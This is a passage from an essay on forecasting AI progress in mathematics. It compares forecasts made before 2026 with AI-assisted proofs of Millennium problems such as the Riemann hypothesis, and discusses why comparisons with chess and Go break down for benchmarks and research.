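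Steady improvement might explain the shape of the curve, but it wouldn't have helped a forecaster in 2025 predict a date. The earlier rate of solutions was useless for that, so the forecaster would still have faced a real jump.

### What people had forecast

Almost nobody who put a date on these problems came close. The most optimistic public forecast with money behind it was a bet from March 2025. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, offered the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu three-to-one odds that by 2030 no AI would write, by itself, a number theory paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. The bet made sense for both only if Litt put the chance of such a paper below 25% and Besiroglu put it above. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that Litt conceded in August 2026, when no such paper existed yet but he expected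 one very soon.

| Date of forecast | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2025 | Will AI solve a Millennium problem before July 2025? | 1% | No | No date |
| Late 2025 | When will anyone solve the next Millennium problem? | September 2031 | September 2026 | −5 |
| Late 2025 | When will someone prove or disprove the Riemann hypothesis? | December 2059 | November 2026 | −33 |
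| July 2026 | The same | 2040s | November 2026 | −14 to −23 |
| November 2026, about a week before the proof | The same | About 2035 | November 2026 | About −9 |

All the forecasts in the table come from Metaculus. The 1% is from *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a question by clearthis and Caracoa, and is a reminder that low forecasts are often right. For the late 2025 dates, 61 people had answered the question about the next problem and only 21 the one about the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026) gives the 2026 dates in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* and cautions that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date. The real expectation in November was therefore probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still well after 2026.

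Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is about an AI solving a Millennium problem alone and getting the proof into a journal. With 14 forecasters, the median date was December 2033 and the chance of this happening before 2030 was 39%. By the time 17 people had answered, the median had moved to December 2035 and the chance had fallen to 26.5%. The 2026 proofs suggest that opinion moved in the wrong direction, but they may not satisfy the question's terms, since Alpöge guided Claude and journals are slow to publish, so these forecasts aren't yet wrong.

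A prediction market with only 16 traders, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, came closer. Its traders put 20% on the actual outcome, a proof by people and AI working together, and 75% on no proof. With so few traders, this may have been luck.

Forecasters had one strong public hint, an October paper proving that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros control the spacing of the primes, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. No one had previously ruled out zeros in a strip of fixed width, and Leech and colleagues quote a number theorist who said no one had imagined doing so without also proving the full hypothesis. A forecaster who took that seriously would have moved their date much earlier. But in August Howlett had correctly told readers, in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve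 math’s hardest problem*, that Claude's progress on a related problem was not a proof, and forecasters could easily have seen the October result as more progress of that kind.

Alpöge did the final stretch of the work privately, using models that Anthropic hadn't released. His own timeline, which Mowshowitz summarises, runs from 6 October to 16 November. The forecaster Peter Wildeford asked Claude how likely such an effort was to succeed within 40 days, and Claude answered 0.05%. Claude later listed its biggest error as not treating the question itself as a sign that the proof might already exist. The superforecaster who ignored DeepMind's choice of a March match date had missed the same kind of clue.

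After the proof came out, a real-money prediction market raised its probability of someone resolving P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 from 5% to above 50% in a week. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but the new price was an overreaction.

Litt attributes his mistake to assuming that a machine able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, as is roughly true of people. He thinks the models still lack many skills that mathematicians use, but know so much and are so strong in some areas that they can do without those skills. His explanation also fits the chess forecasts of 1993. Robert Hyatt listed things chess programs couldn't do, and they still couldn't do most of them when Kasparov lost.

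### Where the comparison with games fails

Chess forecasters could extrapolate from a single rating, but AI in general has no equivalent, and measured progress in the same year varies widely between tests. If each benchmark is treated as an opponent of fixed strength, the Elo formula converts a change in score into points. By this method, AI gained about 216 points in 2025 on SWE-Bench Verified, 365 on OSWorld, 371 on Cybench and 611 on FrontierMath. The FrontierMath gain drops to 135 if the starting score is o3's 24% instead of 2%. None of these figures is the right measure of overall progress, and an average would depend on the choice of tests.

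The tests used in these forecasts also change, unlike the rules of Go. According to Epoch AI, a major update in July 2025 altered most of OSWorld's tasks, and a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. The final RE-Bench figure covers five of the benchmark's seven problems. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of dangers in April, so nobody could score the forecast about it. Scores can also approach a benchmark's ceiling. All the models that Epoch AI had tested on SWE-Bench Verified could together solve 87% of the problems, which leaves little room above the year's best score of 81%.

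Mathematics has the opposite difficulty, because each problem can be used as a test only once. AlphaGo could show how far ahead of professionals it was by playing 60 more games against them. But a theorem stays proved, as djbinder notes, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would reveal little about how much harder a problem the same system could have solved.

Spending is also harder to use in forecasts about research than in forecasts about Go. In Go, a forecaster could work out that 100 times the usual hardware was worth at most about three dan, because people had tested programs at several speeds. Nobody has published comparable measurements for research problems, and the costs vary enormously. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, or about a century of work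 for a single agent, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a typical result in the October release cost between $100 and $1,000. A forecaster who knew both budgets in advance still could not have told which problems the AI would solve.
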